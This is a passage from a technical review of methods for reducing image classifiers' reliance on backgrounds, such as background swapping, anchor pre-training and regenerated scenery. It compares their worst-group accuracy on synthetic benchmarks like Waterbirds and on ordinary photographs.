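The rerun of Chang and colleagues' method used a newer inpainting network than the original and took its masks from CUB's exact outlines. Its masks were better than AutoBackSwap's, but it still scored 13.1 points lower on the ResNet-50 trained without minority pictures. The rerun surrounds birds with inpainted background, while AutoBackSwap puts them on land and water scenes from the same four Places categories as the test. The comparison doesn't show how much of the 13.1-point gap comes from using the test's categories.

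All the methods benefited somewhat from how Roder and Schweighofer chose training settings. They stopped training based on average validation accuracy to avoid using information about backgrounds. But the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so average accuracy on it already favors classifiers that ignore the background. They also considered worst-group validation accuracy when tuning learning rates and similar settings.

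### Which steps matter

If AutoBackSwap gained mainly from matching the test closely, it should do worse when its pictures move away from the test proportions. Roder and Schweighofer compared three rules for choosing the new background. The shares of water below follow from the group counts in the training set, and the accuracies are for the worst group.

| Rule for choosing the scene | Water behind birds, all pictures | Worst group | Water behind birds, no minority | Worst group |
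|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random background type | 50.0 | 93.8 | 50.0 | 92.2 |
| Random label | 50.0 | 93.0 | 50.0 | 92.2 |
| Any picture | 25.9 | 93.1 | 23.2 | 91.7 |

Halving the share of water changed the score by less than a point, and the standard deviations over five runs are 0.4 to 0.9 points. Without minority pictures, label and background type coincide, so the first two rules are the same procedure and their entries are repeats of one experiment. The method therefore needs scenes unrelated to the label, but the exact mix hardly matters. This rules out one overlap that could explain the gain, though all three rules still use the same kinds of scene as the test.

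Realistic backgrounds add little to worst-group accuracy. It fell by only about two points when Roder and Schweighofer replaced AOT-GAN with cruder fillings, such as scrambled patches, scrambled pixels or the picture's average colour. Flat grey and random noise did worst. A background with a smeared hole half covered by another bird evidently breaks the correlation nearly as well as a clean one.

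The quality of the cut matters more than the number of labelled pictures. With grids of 8 by 8 or 4 by 4 cells, worst-group accuracy dropped substantially however many pictures the annotator labelled. Marking a cell as bird when it held a single bird pixel lowered accuracy only slightly, but marking only cells that the bird filled completely lowered it sharply. The detector then learns to leave wings and tails in the backgrounds, so a swapped image can show an incomplete sparrow in front of a scene that still contains a waterbird's tail, which belongs to the wrong class.

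### Scores on generated pictures

A text-to-image model generated the dogs in Spawrious together with their backgrounds, so the benchmark tests whether the gain remains when the test pictures aren't pasted. Roder and Schweighofer cut out the training dogs with a detector trained on 400 pictures with outlines from SAM3, a large segmentation model. The rerun of Chang and colleagues' method used SAM3's outlines directly. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with averages calculated from the six settings.

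| Setting | ERM | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues, rerun | AutoBackSwap | CLIP, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 79.6 |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 90.3 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 87.2 |
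| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 | 79.9 |
| Average | 63.1 | 66.5 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 84.8 |

AutoBackSwap beat ERM by 16.5 points on average, in a test with no pasted edges that could have helped it. In the easy one-to-one setting, its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than ERM's (88.9% against 89.1%), but its average accuracy was 2.5 points higher. ERM had little room to improve in that setting because the shared beach background partly breaks the correlation.

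The largest gain, 38 points, came in the medium one-to-one setting, where the test images include corgis in snow. No training image contains snow, so swapping could not have produced that combination. AutoBackSwap's accuracy on its worst group was 72.5%, so it classified at least that share of the corgis in snow correctly. This is some of the better evidence that swapping teaches a network to rely less on backgrounds in general, including ones absent from its training data.

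AutoBackSwap beats the method of Chang and colleagues by 13.1 points on Waterbirds without minority pictures, but by only 0.8 points on Spawrious. The lead could have shrunk because pasting birds onto real Places scenes helps specifically on a test made the same way. But the masks and the number of classes also changed between the benchmarks, and the counterfactual term may help more on Spawrious. In the easy many-to-many setting, bulldogs and dachshunds share dirt and jungle scenes in training. From dirt scenes with the dogs removed, a model therefore learns to predict neither bulldog nor dachshund, which leaves labrador and corgi, the two breeds that stand on dirt in the test.

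Results are similar on *Spurious Vehicles*, a set of 4,096 pictures that Roder and Schweighofer made with the image generator FLUX.1-schnell. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ERM, 87.5% for Chang and colleagues' method and 87.2% for AutoBackSwap, which reached 90.1% when given exact outlines instead of using its own detector. Each test group has only 256 pictures and the figures come from three runs. The differences among the three swapping results are therefore about the size of the noise, but their lead over ERM is much larger. Since the same generator made the training and test scenes, the results are weak evidence of how these methods handle new kinds of scenery.

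### Zero-shot models on the same tests

CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with the class names. On Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 31.5%, below ERM's. On Spawrious it scored between 79.6% and 92.4%, and in three of the six settings it beat the best method that Roder and Schweighofer trained.

The class names probably matter too, in addition to the causes that Roder and Schweighofer suggest, which are its many training pictures of dogs and the weaker link between breed and scenery. People use the word "corgi" in captions, but "landbird" is Sagawa and colleagues' grouping of about 160 species, and a caption-trained network may not have learned what it covers. Published zero-shot scores differ accordingly. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) averaged 40 phrasings of each class name for a smaller CLIP model and got 51.3% on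 the worst group. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL reached 70.6% with a prompt that told it to ignore the background, but did much worse without that instruction. A low zero-shot score on Waterbirds therefore reflects both reliance on scenery and uncertainty about what the labels mean.

### Pre-training on pasted birds

Zaazou and Thomas moved the pasting to an earlier stage. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), changes CLIP's image encoder before it meets the benchmark. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. They first found that CLIP's embedding of an object on a scene is close to the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the scene alone. Over 300,000 composites, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a similar model, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for networks of the same size trained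 without captions. (A cosine of 1 would mean that the two point in exactly the same direction.)

If embeddings add up in this way, averaging can cancel the scenery. For each bird x, a frozen copy of the encoder, f*, embeds the bird on K random scenes b_k, and the normalised average becomes the bird's anchor:

$$\bar z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^{*}\big(\text{paste}(x,b_k)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\bar z}{\lVert \bar z\rVert}$$

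The bird's part of the embedding is the same in every term. The scenes' parts average out to a constant that is the same for every bird and so carries no information about the class, and the variance of what remains falls in proportion to 1/K. In the second phase, the trainable encoder f learns to map the same bird on new scenes, x̂, to its anchor by minimising

$$L = 1 - \frac{f(\hat x)\cdot a}{\lVert f(\hat x)\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert}$$

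They used K = 10 and gave each bird five new scenes, drawn from 50 Places categories. They then froze the encoder and trained a single linear layer on the ordinary Waterbirds training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with the usual 95% pairing and then with 100%, which leaves no minority pictures in the training set.

| Training | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
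|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged encoder | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| DFR | 91.3 | – | 92.2 | – |
| Same composites, ordinary loss | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
| BAP | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

The third row is a control trained on the same composites for the same time, but directly on the class labels, which makes it a form of background swapping. At 100% correlation it accounts for 47 of CLIP's 67 points of improvement. The remaining 20 points seem to come from the anchors, but the split depends on the starting network. When Zaazou and Thomas repeated the test with four published versions of CLIP, the control scored between 63.6% and 87.4%, and BAP between 91.1% and 92.2%. Starting from OpenAI's version, the control accounted for 95% of the gain.

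The control is also handicapped by its last step, which fits a linear layer to the original, fully correlated pictures and can make its predictions depend on the background again. AutoBackSwap never trains its classifier on the original pictures, which may be why it reached 92.2% on a comparable task with a different network, while the control scored 71.4%. BAP has the same last step as the control, but its encoder gives the linear layer little information about the background. After BAP's training, the encoder could hardly recognise scenes. Its accuracy on pictures of oceans, for example, fell from 81% to 1%. Further training of the whole encoder on Waterbirds quickly undid the benefit.

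Mask errors also affect BAP differently from AutoBackSwap. BAP's worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with exact masks, 90.5% with masks that cut into the bird, 89.9% with masks that left some of the original background around it, and 82.5% with plain rectangles. Cutting into the bird lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, probably because BAP's backgrounds come straight from Places, so they contain no leftover parts of the bird.

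In one ablation, Zaazou and Thomas dropped the anchors and trained the encoder to map every waterbird to one random direction and every landbird to another. The encoder still scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, which they call an in-distribution test because it pairs CUB birds with Places scenes, as the pre-training does. On two tasks from CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, its worst-group scores were 11.7% and 7.1%. In each task the classifier must tell two landbirds apart, such as a ptarmigan and a prairie-chicken, but an encoder trained to treat all landbirds alike has lost the information needed to do so. The final layer can then use only the scenery, and in most of the test the pairing of bird and scenery is the reverse of that in training. The ablation's design therefore partly explains the low scores, but the result does show that an encoder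 can score above 90% on Waterbirds and be useless for other birds.

The full method did better on photographs. It beat the unchanged encoders by more than ten points in worst-group accuracy on both CounterAnimal tasks, where each species appeared in only one kind of surroundings during training. On NICO++, which has photographs of objects in varied contexts, it beat unchanged CLIP by 30 points at telling cars from trucks, although its pre-training included no trucks. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that, for some models, the accuracy gap between CounterAnimal's usual and unusual surroundings does not come from backgrounds alone. The unusual photographs may be harder in other ways, which would affect the absolute scores more than a comparison of two encoders on the same photographs.

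All of Roder and Schweighofer's test sets are synthetic, including those in the appendix, so AutoBackSwap's performance on ordinary photographs is unknown.

### Leaked pictures and shared construction

A method may be trained on a benchmark's own test material or on new material made the same way. Only the first problem has a simple remedy, which is to remove the test material from training. Zaazou and Thomas compared the file names of their CUB birds with the Waterbirds list and excluded every bird in the validation or test set. Because Waterbirds uses all 11,788 CUB photographs, this leaves exactly the 4,795 birds in its training set. They describe no such filter for the scenes, although they did keep training and test backgrounds separate in another benchmark, which pastes men and women onto kitchens and building sites. Their 50 Places categories included oceans, so some test scenes may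 have appeared in pre-training. The harm is probably small, since each scene was placed behind birds of both classes and so did not predict the label, but the encoder may have learned to ignore those scenes. AutoBackSwap avoids the problem by using only training pictures.

Excluding every test picture by file name doesn't remove the second kind of overlap, because the training pictures can still have the same sort of outline, edge and scenery as the test pictures. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method with less of this overlap, in which an image generator redraws the scenery around each bird. The method still prompts for two water scenes and two land scenes, chosen to cover the backgrounds in the benchmark. Wang and Lu's partner pictures overlap more. They keep each bird's position, size and edge,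 and replace only the scene with one of the opposite type from the same part of the dataset.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses both kinds of edit in one method, PEEL, which looks for cues that a network relies on, edits them out of training pictures, and retrains the network on the results. In one version, a language model reads the network's mistakes and picks edits from a library of the benchmarks' own operations, such as the Waterbirds background replacement. In another, a segmentation network and an image generator make the edits.

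| Method | Outlines | How bird and scene join | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds test set | CUB masks | Pasted | Ocean, lake and two kinds of forest, from Places |
| Chang and colleagues | Supplied with the dataset | Bird stays in place, surroundings filled | Noise or shuffled pixels, and emptied training scenes |
| AutoBackSwap | Estimated from 287 labelled pictures | Pasted, after resizing and rotation | The training scenes, with the old bird filled in |
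| BAP | CUB masks | Pasted, with a slightly blurred edge | 50 Places categories, including ocean |
| *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* | Object masks | Scene generated around the bird | Generated ocean, lake, mountains and forest |
| Wang and Lu | CUB masks | The benchmark's own paste | Scenes of the opposite type from the same split |
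| PEEL, library edits | The benchmark's | The benchmark's | The benchmark's |
| PEEL, generated edits | Estimated by a network | Scene generated around the object | Generated from text |

With library edits, PEEL beat every method using group labels that Alavi compared it with, on both Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With generated edits, it improved on ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the library edits. Of the results here, this comparison comes closest to measuring how much a method gains when its edits are made the same way as the benchmark, because Alavi ran the same general procedure with edits that matched the tests and with edits that did not.

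Generated edits can also be worse for an ordinary reason, which is that they make mistakes. A generator may erase the duck's bill while redrawing the lake, and the picture then keeps a label that its bird no longer supports. Alavi worked out, for a simple linear model with balanced classes, how many such errors a classifier can absorb. Let p be the probability that the bird's own features point to the right label, and ρ the probability that a background cue does. If the edits leave one such cue in place, every group is still classified correctly as long as the share of bad edits stays below

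$$\delta^{*} = \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

With p = 0.99 and ρ = 0.95, the limit is about 4%. If the edits remove the cue completely, ρ is effectively 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. Exact pasting removes the scene completely and leaves the bird intact, so it stays far from either limit on Waterbirds. A generator that leaves a little of the old lake around the bird and damages 5% of the pictures would fail in this model, even if its scenes were far more realistic than the test's.

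## Tests on ordinary photographs

If a model improves on ordinary photographs, such as the camera-trap pictures that Gao and colleagues used, familiarity with pasted test pictures can't explain the gain. Other collections allow similar checks with dogs, foxes or household objects. But researchers don't control what ordinary photographs contain, so a gain on them is harder to interpret than a gain on Waterbirds.

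### How photographs get their groups

Sagawa and colleagues know the group of every Waterbirds picture because they chose its scene. To find the group of an ordinary photograph, somebody has to look at it, run a detector over it, or rely on a record of where the camera stood. The table describes four collections. MetaShift and NICO++ both contain many kinds of object, so for these the table describes the subsets in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*.

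| Collection | Label | What defines the group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift subset | Cat or dog | Another object in the picture | Cats with sofas and beds, dogs with benches and bikes | Both animals with shelves |
| NICO++ subset | Fox or wolf | The setting | Both animals in four settings (grass, outdoor, rock, water) | Both animals in autumn and dim settings |
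| SpuCoAnimals | Landbird, waterbird, small dog or big dog | The type of background | About 95% of each class on its usual background | Both backgrounds equally often |
| iWildCam | Species | The camera | Some cameras | Cameras that supplied no training pictures |

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) drew SpuCoAnimals from ImageNet in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. Waterbirds usually appear with lakes, rivers and sea, landbirds with grass and trees, small dogs on beds, couches and floors, and big dogs on grass, in parks and on roads. ImageNet is large enough to supply 500 training images per class that are exceptions to these pairings, and 500 images for each of the eight test groups.

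The other two subsets are much smaller. The MetaShift test has 201 cats and 259 dogs, and the smallest NICO++ test group has 113 pictures. At ERM's accuracies on these sets, the sampling error is about 3.4 points for the MetaShift cats and 4.1 points for the NICO++ group, compared with 1.8 points for a Waterbirds group of 642.

A group label also describes only part of a photograph. The MetaShift test counts shelves as a new context, but shelves are usually indoors, as the cats in the training photographs were. A classifier that has learned "indoors means cat" would do well on cats beside shelves and badly on dogs beside shelves. In iWildCam the group label is exact, since every picture comes from a known camera, but it covers everything that varies with the camera's location, including the light, the vegetation and the local mix of species.

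Researchers cannot set the strength of the correlation either. In the NICO++ subset, foxes and wolves both appear in all four training settings. Even in grass, the setting that best predicts the animal, only 401 of 640 pictures show foxes. Learning which animal is more common in each setting therefore helps a classifier little, so worst-group accuracy on this subset mostly measures how well it classifies animals in unfamiliar settings.

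Photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds can be harder to classify for reasons besides the background, such as distance or poor light. The doubts about CounterAnimal, which Zaazou and Thomas used to test their pre-training method, concern such differences.

### Regenerated backgrounds on three test sets

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (July 2026) gives the most direct comparison, because it compares one method with the same baselines on both composites and photographs. A detector and a segmentation network first find the animal in each training picture. An image generator, FLUX.1-Fill, then draws four new backgrounds around it. Finally, the method pastes the original animal back with a slightly shrunken, blurred outline, so the training pictures contain softened cut edges.

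The network then learns to give two versions of the same animal similar representations. If z_u and z_v are its outputs for the two versions, it minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_u,z_v)/\tau)}{\sum_{n\neq u}\exp(\text{sim}(z_u,z_n)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all other pictures in the batch, and τ = 0.2 sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. Since the two versions share only the animal, the network can lower this loss by representing the animal and dropping the scenery. In a second stage the network learns the labels, first with equal weight on every group and then with group DRO. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

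| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Regenerated backgrounds | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |
| Gain over ERM | 21.7 | 20.4 | 12.5 |
| Gain over group DRO | 0.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |

The method improves on ERM by about as much on MetaShift as on Waterbirds, and by a little over half as much on NICO++. Some of the difference comes from ERM's error rate, which varies between datasets. The method removes 74% of ERM's worst-group errors on Waterbirds and about half on both MetaShift and NICO++.

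ERM is a weak baseline here, however, because the new method uses group labels and ends with group DRO. On Waterbirds, group DRO alone accounts for 20.8 of the 21.7 points, without editing any pictures. On the photographs it accounts for 5.8 and 1.2 points. MetaShift's training set contains no cats outdoors and no dogs indoors, so group DRO has no exceptions to upweight. The regenerated pictures supply those exceptions, which may be why the method's advantage over group DRO is so much larger on MetaShift. Waterbirds leaves little room for improvement over group DRO.

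The paper tested each stage's contribution only on Waterbirds. Training with group DRO on the generated pictures, without the stage that aligns different versions of the same animal, gave 89.6%, slightly below group DRO's 91.6% on the original pictures. The new backgrounds alone therefore brought no measurable benefit on this benchmark. Without the same test on MetaShift, it is unclear how much of the 14.6 points comes from the new backgrounds and how much from the alignment.

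The image generator's prompts also affect construction overlap. For Waterbirds, three of the four prompts match kinds of scene in the test. For MetaShift, the prompts describe bedrooms, living rooms, a park with a bench and a street scene with a bicycle. They don't include shelves, but the method places dogs in bedrooms and living rooms, which is close to a dog beside a shelf. The NICO++ prompts were deliberately written without autumn or dim scenes, so NICO++ is the cleanest test of the three, and it also has the smallest gain over ERM.

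The paper claims the best score on NICO++, but its method scored 87.4% against DFR's 87.3%, with standard deviations of nearly four points for both. DFR retrains on validation pictures, which in this subset come from the same autumn and dim settings as the test pictures. The new method matched DFR without generating pictures in either setting.

Editing photographs is also harder than editing composites. The method discards a generated picture if its detector no longer finds the animal, and skips training pictures in which it never found one. With four new versions of each original, the training sets should grow fivefold. Waterbirds did, from 4,756 pictures to 23,780, but NICO++ fell 17% short of the full number and MetaShift 29% short. A cat half hidden by a cushion may be harder to detect than a bird pasted in full view.

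### Two other augmentations

A method need not paste anything to do well on Waterbirds. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, first train an ordinary classifier. For each training picture x they then pick a target label ỹ and search for a nearby picture x̃ that the classifier assigns to it:

$$\tilde x = \arg\min_{x'} \; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}(x',\tilde y) - \tau\,\hat q(x',\tilde y) + \beta\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_0$$

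The first term keeps the new picture close to the old one. The loss 𝓛 falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target label. The estimate q̂ measures how typical the picture is of the target class, and the last term counts the changed pixels to keep the edit small. A second classifier is then trained on the altered pictures with their target labels and tested on unaltered pictures with their true labels. Sadiku and colleagues choose the targets at random, so a picture's original contents, including its scenery, should no longer predict the label.

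On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% with ordinary training (ERM) to 76.1%, a gain of 11.1 points (the paper's text rounds it to 12%). On SpuCoAnimals, ordinary training reached 65.6%, and training on other kinds of altered picture reached 56% to 58%. Sadiku and colleagues claim an advantage over those other kinds there, but claim to beat ordinary training only on Waterbirds. Overall accuracy on SpuCoAnimals fell from 83.1% to 81.8%.

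The edits here do not resemble the Waterbirds construction, so overlap cannot explain why the method beats ERM on Waterbirds. Evidently, a gain can fail to carry over to photographs for other reasons. One possible reason is the choice of starting network. Joshi and colleagues used a network pre-trained with CLIP for SpuCoAnimals, because one pre-trained on ImageNet may already have learned from the test photographs. Their ERM baseline scored 39.0% on the worst group, 27 points below that of Sadiku and colleagues, who fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50. If that ResNet-50 was pre-trained on ImageNet, as such networks usually are, it would have left less room for improvement.

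ALIA (Automated Language-guided Image Augmentation), an earlier method that Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses text to decide which backgrounds to generate. It captions a set of example pictures, summarises the captions into descriptions of settings, and has an image generator edit the training pictures to match. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024), which ran ALIA as a baseline on Waterbirds and iWildCam, describes the example pictures as coming from the test distribution. ALIA can therefore overlap with a test through its prompts, even when the two share no masks, scenes or paste operation. On Waterbirds, for example, if the example pictures show oceans, lakes and forests, the generator will draw those settings.

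*A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) summarises the original results. On Waterbirds, ALIA improved class-balanced accuracy by 7% compared with other augmentations, but adding real data gave higher overall accuracy. On iWildCam, ALIA outperformed all the baselines, including adding real data. On the ordinary species labels of CUB, it outperformed the other augmentations but not the real data. Class-balanced accuracy averages over the classes, so the 7% is not comparable with a gain in worst-group accuracy. The results show an advantage for ALIA on wildlife photographs as well as on composites.

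### Larger gains on a harder set

Joshi and colleagues compared eight methods, none of which edits pictures, with ERM on Waterbirds and SpuCoAnimals. They drew 16 random settings for each method, kept the three with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, and repeated each one three times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for ERM and five of the methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | SpuCoAnimals | Gain, Waterbirds | Gain, SpuCoAnimals |
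|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 | 39.0 | – | – |
| SPARE | 91.6 | 61.6 | 11.5 | 22.6 |
| DFR | 90.6 | 66.5 | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Balanced groups | 88.1 | 69.9 | 8.0 | 30.9 |
| Group DRO | 85.7 | 67.1 | 5.6 | 28.1 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 70.1 | 10.2 | 31.1 |

Here the gains on photographs are two to five times as large as those on composites. The final scores are also about 20 points lower, since ERM starts at 39.0% on SpuCoAnimals and 80.1% on Waterbirds. SpuCoAnimals has four classes instead of two, and some, such as small and big dogs, are hard to tell apart on any background. The networks also differ, because Joshi and colleagues used an ImageNet-trained one for Waterbirds. Any of these differences could change the size of a gain without changing how well a method removes reliance on backgrounds.

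ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies from 65.0% to 80.1% across these papers, so one paper's baseline cannot serve for another's result.

Within each paper, the gains on MetaShift's photographs are about equal to those on composites, and the gains on NICO++ are smaller. On SpuCoAnimals, reweighting methods gain more than they do on composites, but Sadiku and colleagues apparently found no gain. Chang and colleagues' filling method gained less on new cameras than on Waterbirds, though its camera scores use a different measure. No constant discount would turn a Waterbirds gain into an expected gain on photographs.

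### Models that nobody trained on the benchmark

Many image models now answer questions about pictures without further training. They never learn the 95/5 pairing in the Waterbirds training set, so any reliance on water or forest comes from their original training data. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpurLens* that Waterbirds suits such models poorly. A model may make mistakes because the pictures are synthetic and unlike its training data, and these mistakes could look like reliance on the background.

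The test used a prompt that listed the waterbird families and asked whether the picture showed a waterbird. The table gives the accuracy of three open models in percent.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94.6 | 81.4 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA | 59.3 | 13.2 | 77.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama | 94.3 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 70.9 |

An unfamiliar style can explain low accuracy across all four columns, as in Llama's 70.9% for landbirds on land. It does not easily explain the difference between columns for the same kind of bird, because a landbird over water is no more synthetic than a landbird in a forest. Moving the birds to the other background lowered accuracy by 13 to 46 points, and Hosseini and colleagues also read these gaps as evidence of reliance on background. The warning still applies to the size of the gaps, since a model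 may rely more on the background when the bird looks odd. CLIP's low zero-shot score on Waterbirds is ambiguous in the same way.

For ordinary photographs they built a procedure, SpurLens, that finds misleading cues automatically:

1. GPT-4 proposes 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a given object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and filters out those that are part of the object or hard to detect.
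2. A detector scores every photograph for each proposed cue.
3. For each cue, the procedure selects the 50 or 100 photographs with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest.
4. It asks the model in three wordings whether the object is present. The gap is the accuracy with the cue minus the accuracy without it.
5. The cue with the largest gap represents the object, and the final figure averages over all objects.

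In photographs that contained the object, five models tested on three collections recognised it 5.9 to 20.4 percentage points more often when the cue was present. In COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of photographs with the cue and 67.6% of those without it. In photographs without the object, models wrongly reported it 5 to 26 times as often when the cue was present, though the rate never exceeded 22%. Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of photographs of street scenes and 83% of those set in unusual places, such as a warehouse.

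The detector's group labels are fairly reliable. People agreed with them on 93% of sampled COCO pictures and 89% of sampled ImageNet pictures. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced the detector's labels with human ones for 20 object-cue pairs, the gaps hardly changed (the correlation was 0.988).

Step 5 inflates the gaps, because it picks the largest of many noisy estimates. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time whether or not a cue is present. With 50 photographs that contain the cue and 50 that don't, the measured gap would have a standard deviation of about six points from chance alone. The largest of ten such gaps would average about nine points, even though none of the cues affects accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence that they are statistically significant. But the real effects are probably somewhat smaller than the reported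 ones, and a gap of 20 points is much stronger evidence than a gap of six.

Even with this inflation, most of the gaps on photographs are smaller than those on Waterbirds. Recognising a fire hydrant is easier than sorting birds by habitat, and photographs rarely show an object against a background associated with a different answer. A fire hydrant in a warehouse is only missing its usual background, whereas a landbird over water has the background usually found with waterbirds.

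Hosseini and colleagues warned models about misleading backgrounds, listed the likely cues, and even named the strongest cue for the object in question, but none of these prompts substantially reduced the gap on photographs. By contrast, Qwen3-VL did much better on Waterbirds when Zaazou and Thomas told it to ignore the background. The two studies used different models and questions, but a simple instruction may help more on a benchmark with one obvious cue than on photographs with many.

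### SpuriVerse and fine-tuning on generated pictures

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's errors instead of proposed cues. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. It then attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading feature, and human annotators accepted 194 of these attributions. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

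Yang and colleagues checked each remaining case by using Stable Diffusion to generate ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. With ten pictures per set, a 30-point gap is only three correct answers and can easily arise by chance, so the feature may not explain the gap in some of the 124 cases that passed.

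The best of 15 models answered 37.9% of the 124 real questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On other questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The best score is low largely because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on them. The result shows that many models are misled by the same cues, but not how often such cues cause errors in ordinary use. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

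The fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to background swapping, because it trains on synthetic pictures and tests on real ones. Yang and colleagues divided the 124 cases so that no type of misleading cue appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives Llama-3.2-11B's accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuned on | Real pictures with a misleading cue | Generated pictures with a misleading cue | Other questions |
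|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 39.2 | 73.4 |
| Other questions | 48.8 | 51.4 | 71.2 |
| Real pictures with a cue | 59.2 | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| Generated pictures with a cue | 80.0 | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| Generated pictures and other questions | 71.2 | 68.9 | 64.7 |

Training on generated pictures raised accuracy by 38.4 points on real pictures and by 39.9 points on generated ones. If the model had only adapted to Stable Diffusion's style, the second gain should have been much larger, as it was in Bansal and Grover's experiment with ImageNet classes. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gain was larger on real pictures than on generated ones (43.2 points against 33.7). Training on generated pictures worked better than training on real ones partly because there were ten times as many of them. The test on real pictures used only about 25 pictures per run, and its standard deviations reach nine points.

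Instead of learning to attend to the whole picture, the model may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every training case with a cue. That would improve its accuracy on new cases of this kind, real or generated, but reduce it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Adding such questions to the training set recovered about half of the loss but reduced accuracy on the real misleading cases by 9 to 14 points. Chang and colleagues' counterfactual pictures raise the same problem, because they may have taught a network the reverse of the original correlation.

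Yang and colleagues conclude from the trade-off that models rely on such shortcuts for part of their performance. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model has acquired a new bias against likely answers. The experiment does not distinguish between the two because the ordinary questions have no labels showing which cues are helpful.

### When the background is evidence

Some of those shortcuts are good evidence. Rain is more likely when there is an umbrella in the photograph, and birdwatchers identify species by habitat as well as by size and shape, colour pattern and behaviour. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen, 2023) gives the example of the Acadian flycatcher and the least flycatcher, which look alike, but the Acadian lives in swamps and the least at the edges of woods.

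Worst-group accuracy can penalise a classifier for using this kind of evidence correctly. Suppose a classifier cannot tell two equally common bird species apart by appearance, and 90% of each species lives in its own habitat. If the classifier answers by habitat, it is right 90% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it misidentifies every bird outside its usual habitat. If it ignores habitat and guesses at random, its overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy are both 50%.

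Nguyen and colleagues measured how much habitat helps classifiers identify birds in real photographs. They cut the birds out of photographs in CUB and in NABirds, a larger collection with 555 classes, and filled the holes with an inpainting network. They then trained classifiers on the original photographs mixed with one of three kinds of composite, which placed each bird in scenes from its own species, from species with similar habitats, or from unrelated habitats. The third kind is background-swap augmentation that deliberately avoids plausible scenes. The table shows percent accuracy on unaltered test photographs and on test birds against a black background, with changes in percentage points.

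| Network, collection | Photographs, no augmentation | Unrelated habitats | Own species' habitats | Black background, no augmentation | Unrelated habitats | Own species' habitats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 86.81 | −0.55 | +0.21 | 76.08 | +2.86 | +0.67 |
| Transformer, CUB | 89.18 | −0.29 | +0.21 | 81.74 | +5.25 | +3.80 |
| ResNet-50, NABirds | 80.23 | −1.02 | +0.49 | 65.18 | +4.00 | +2.18 |
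| Transformer, NABirds | 88.42 | −0.66 | +0.33 | 80.83 | +5.16 | +3.49 |

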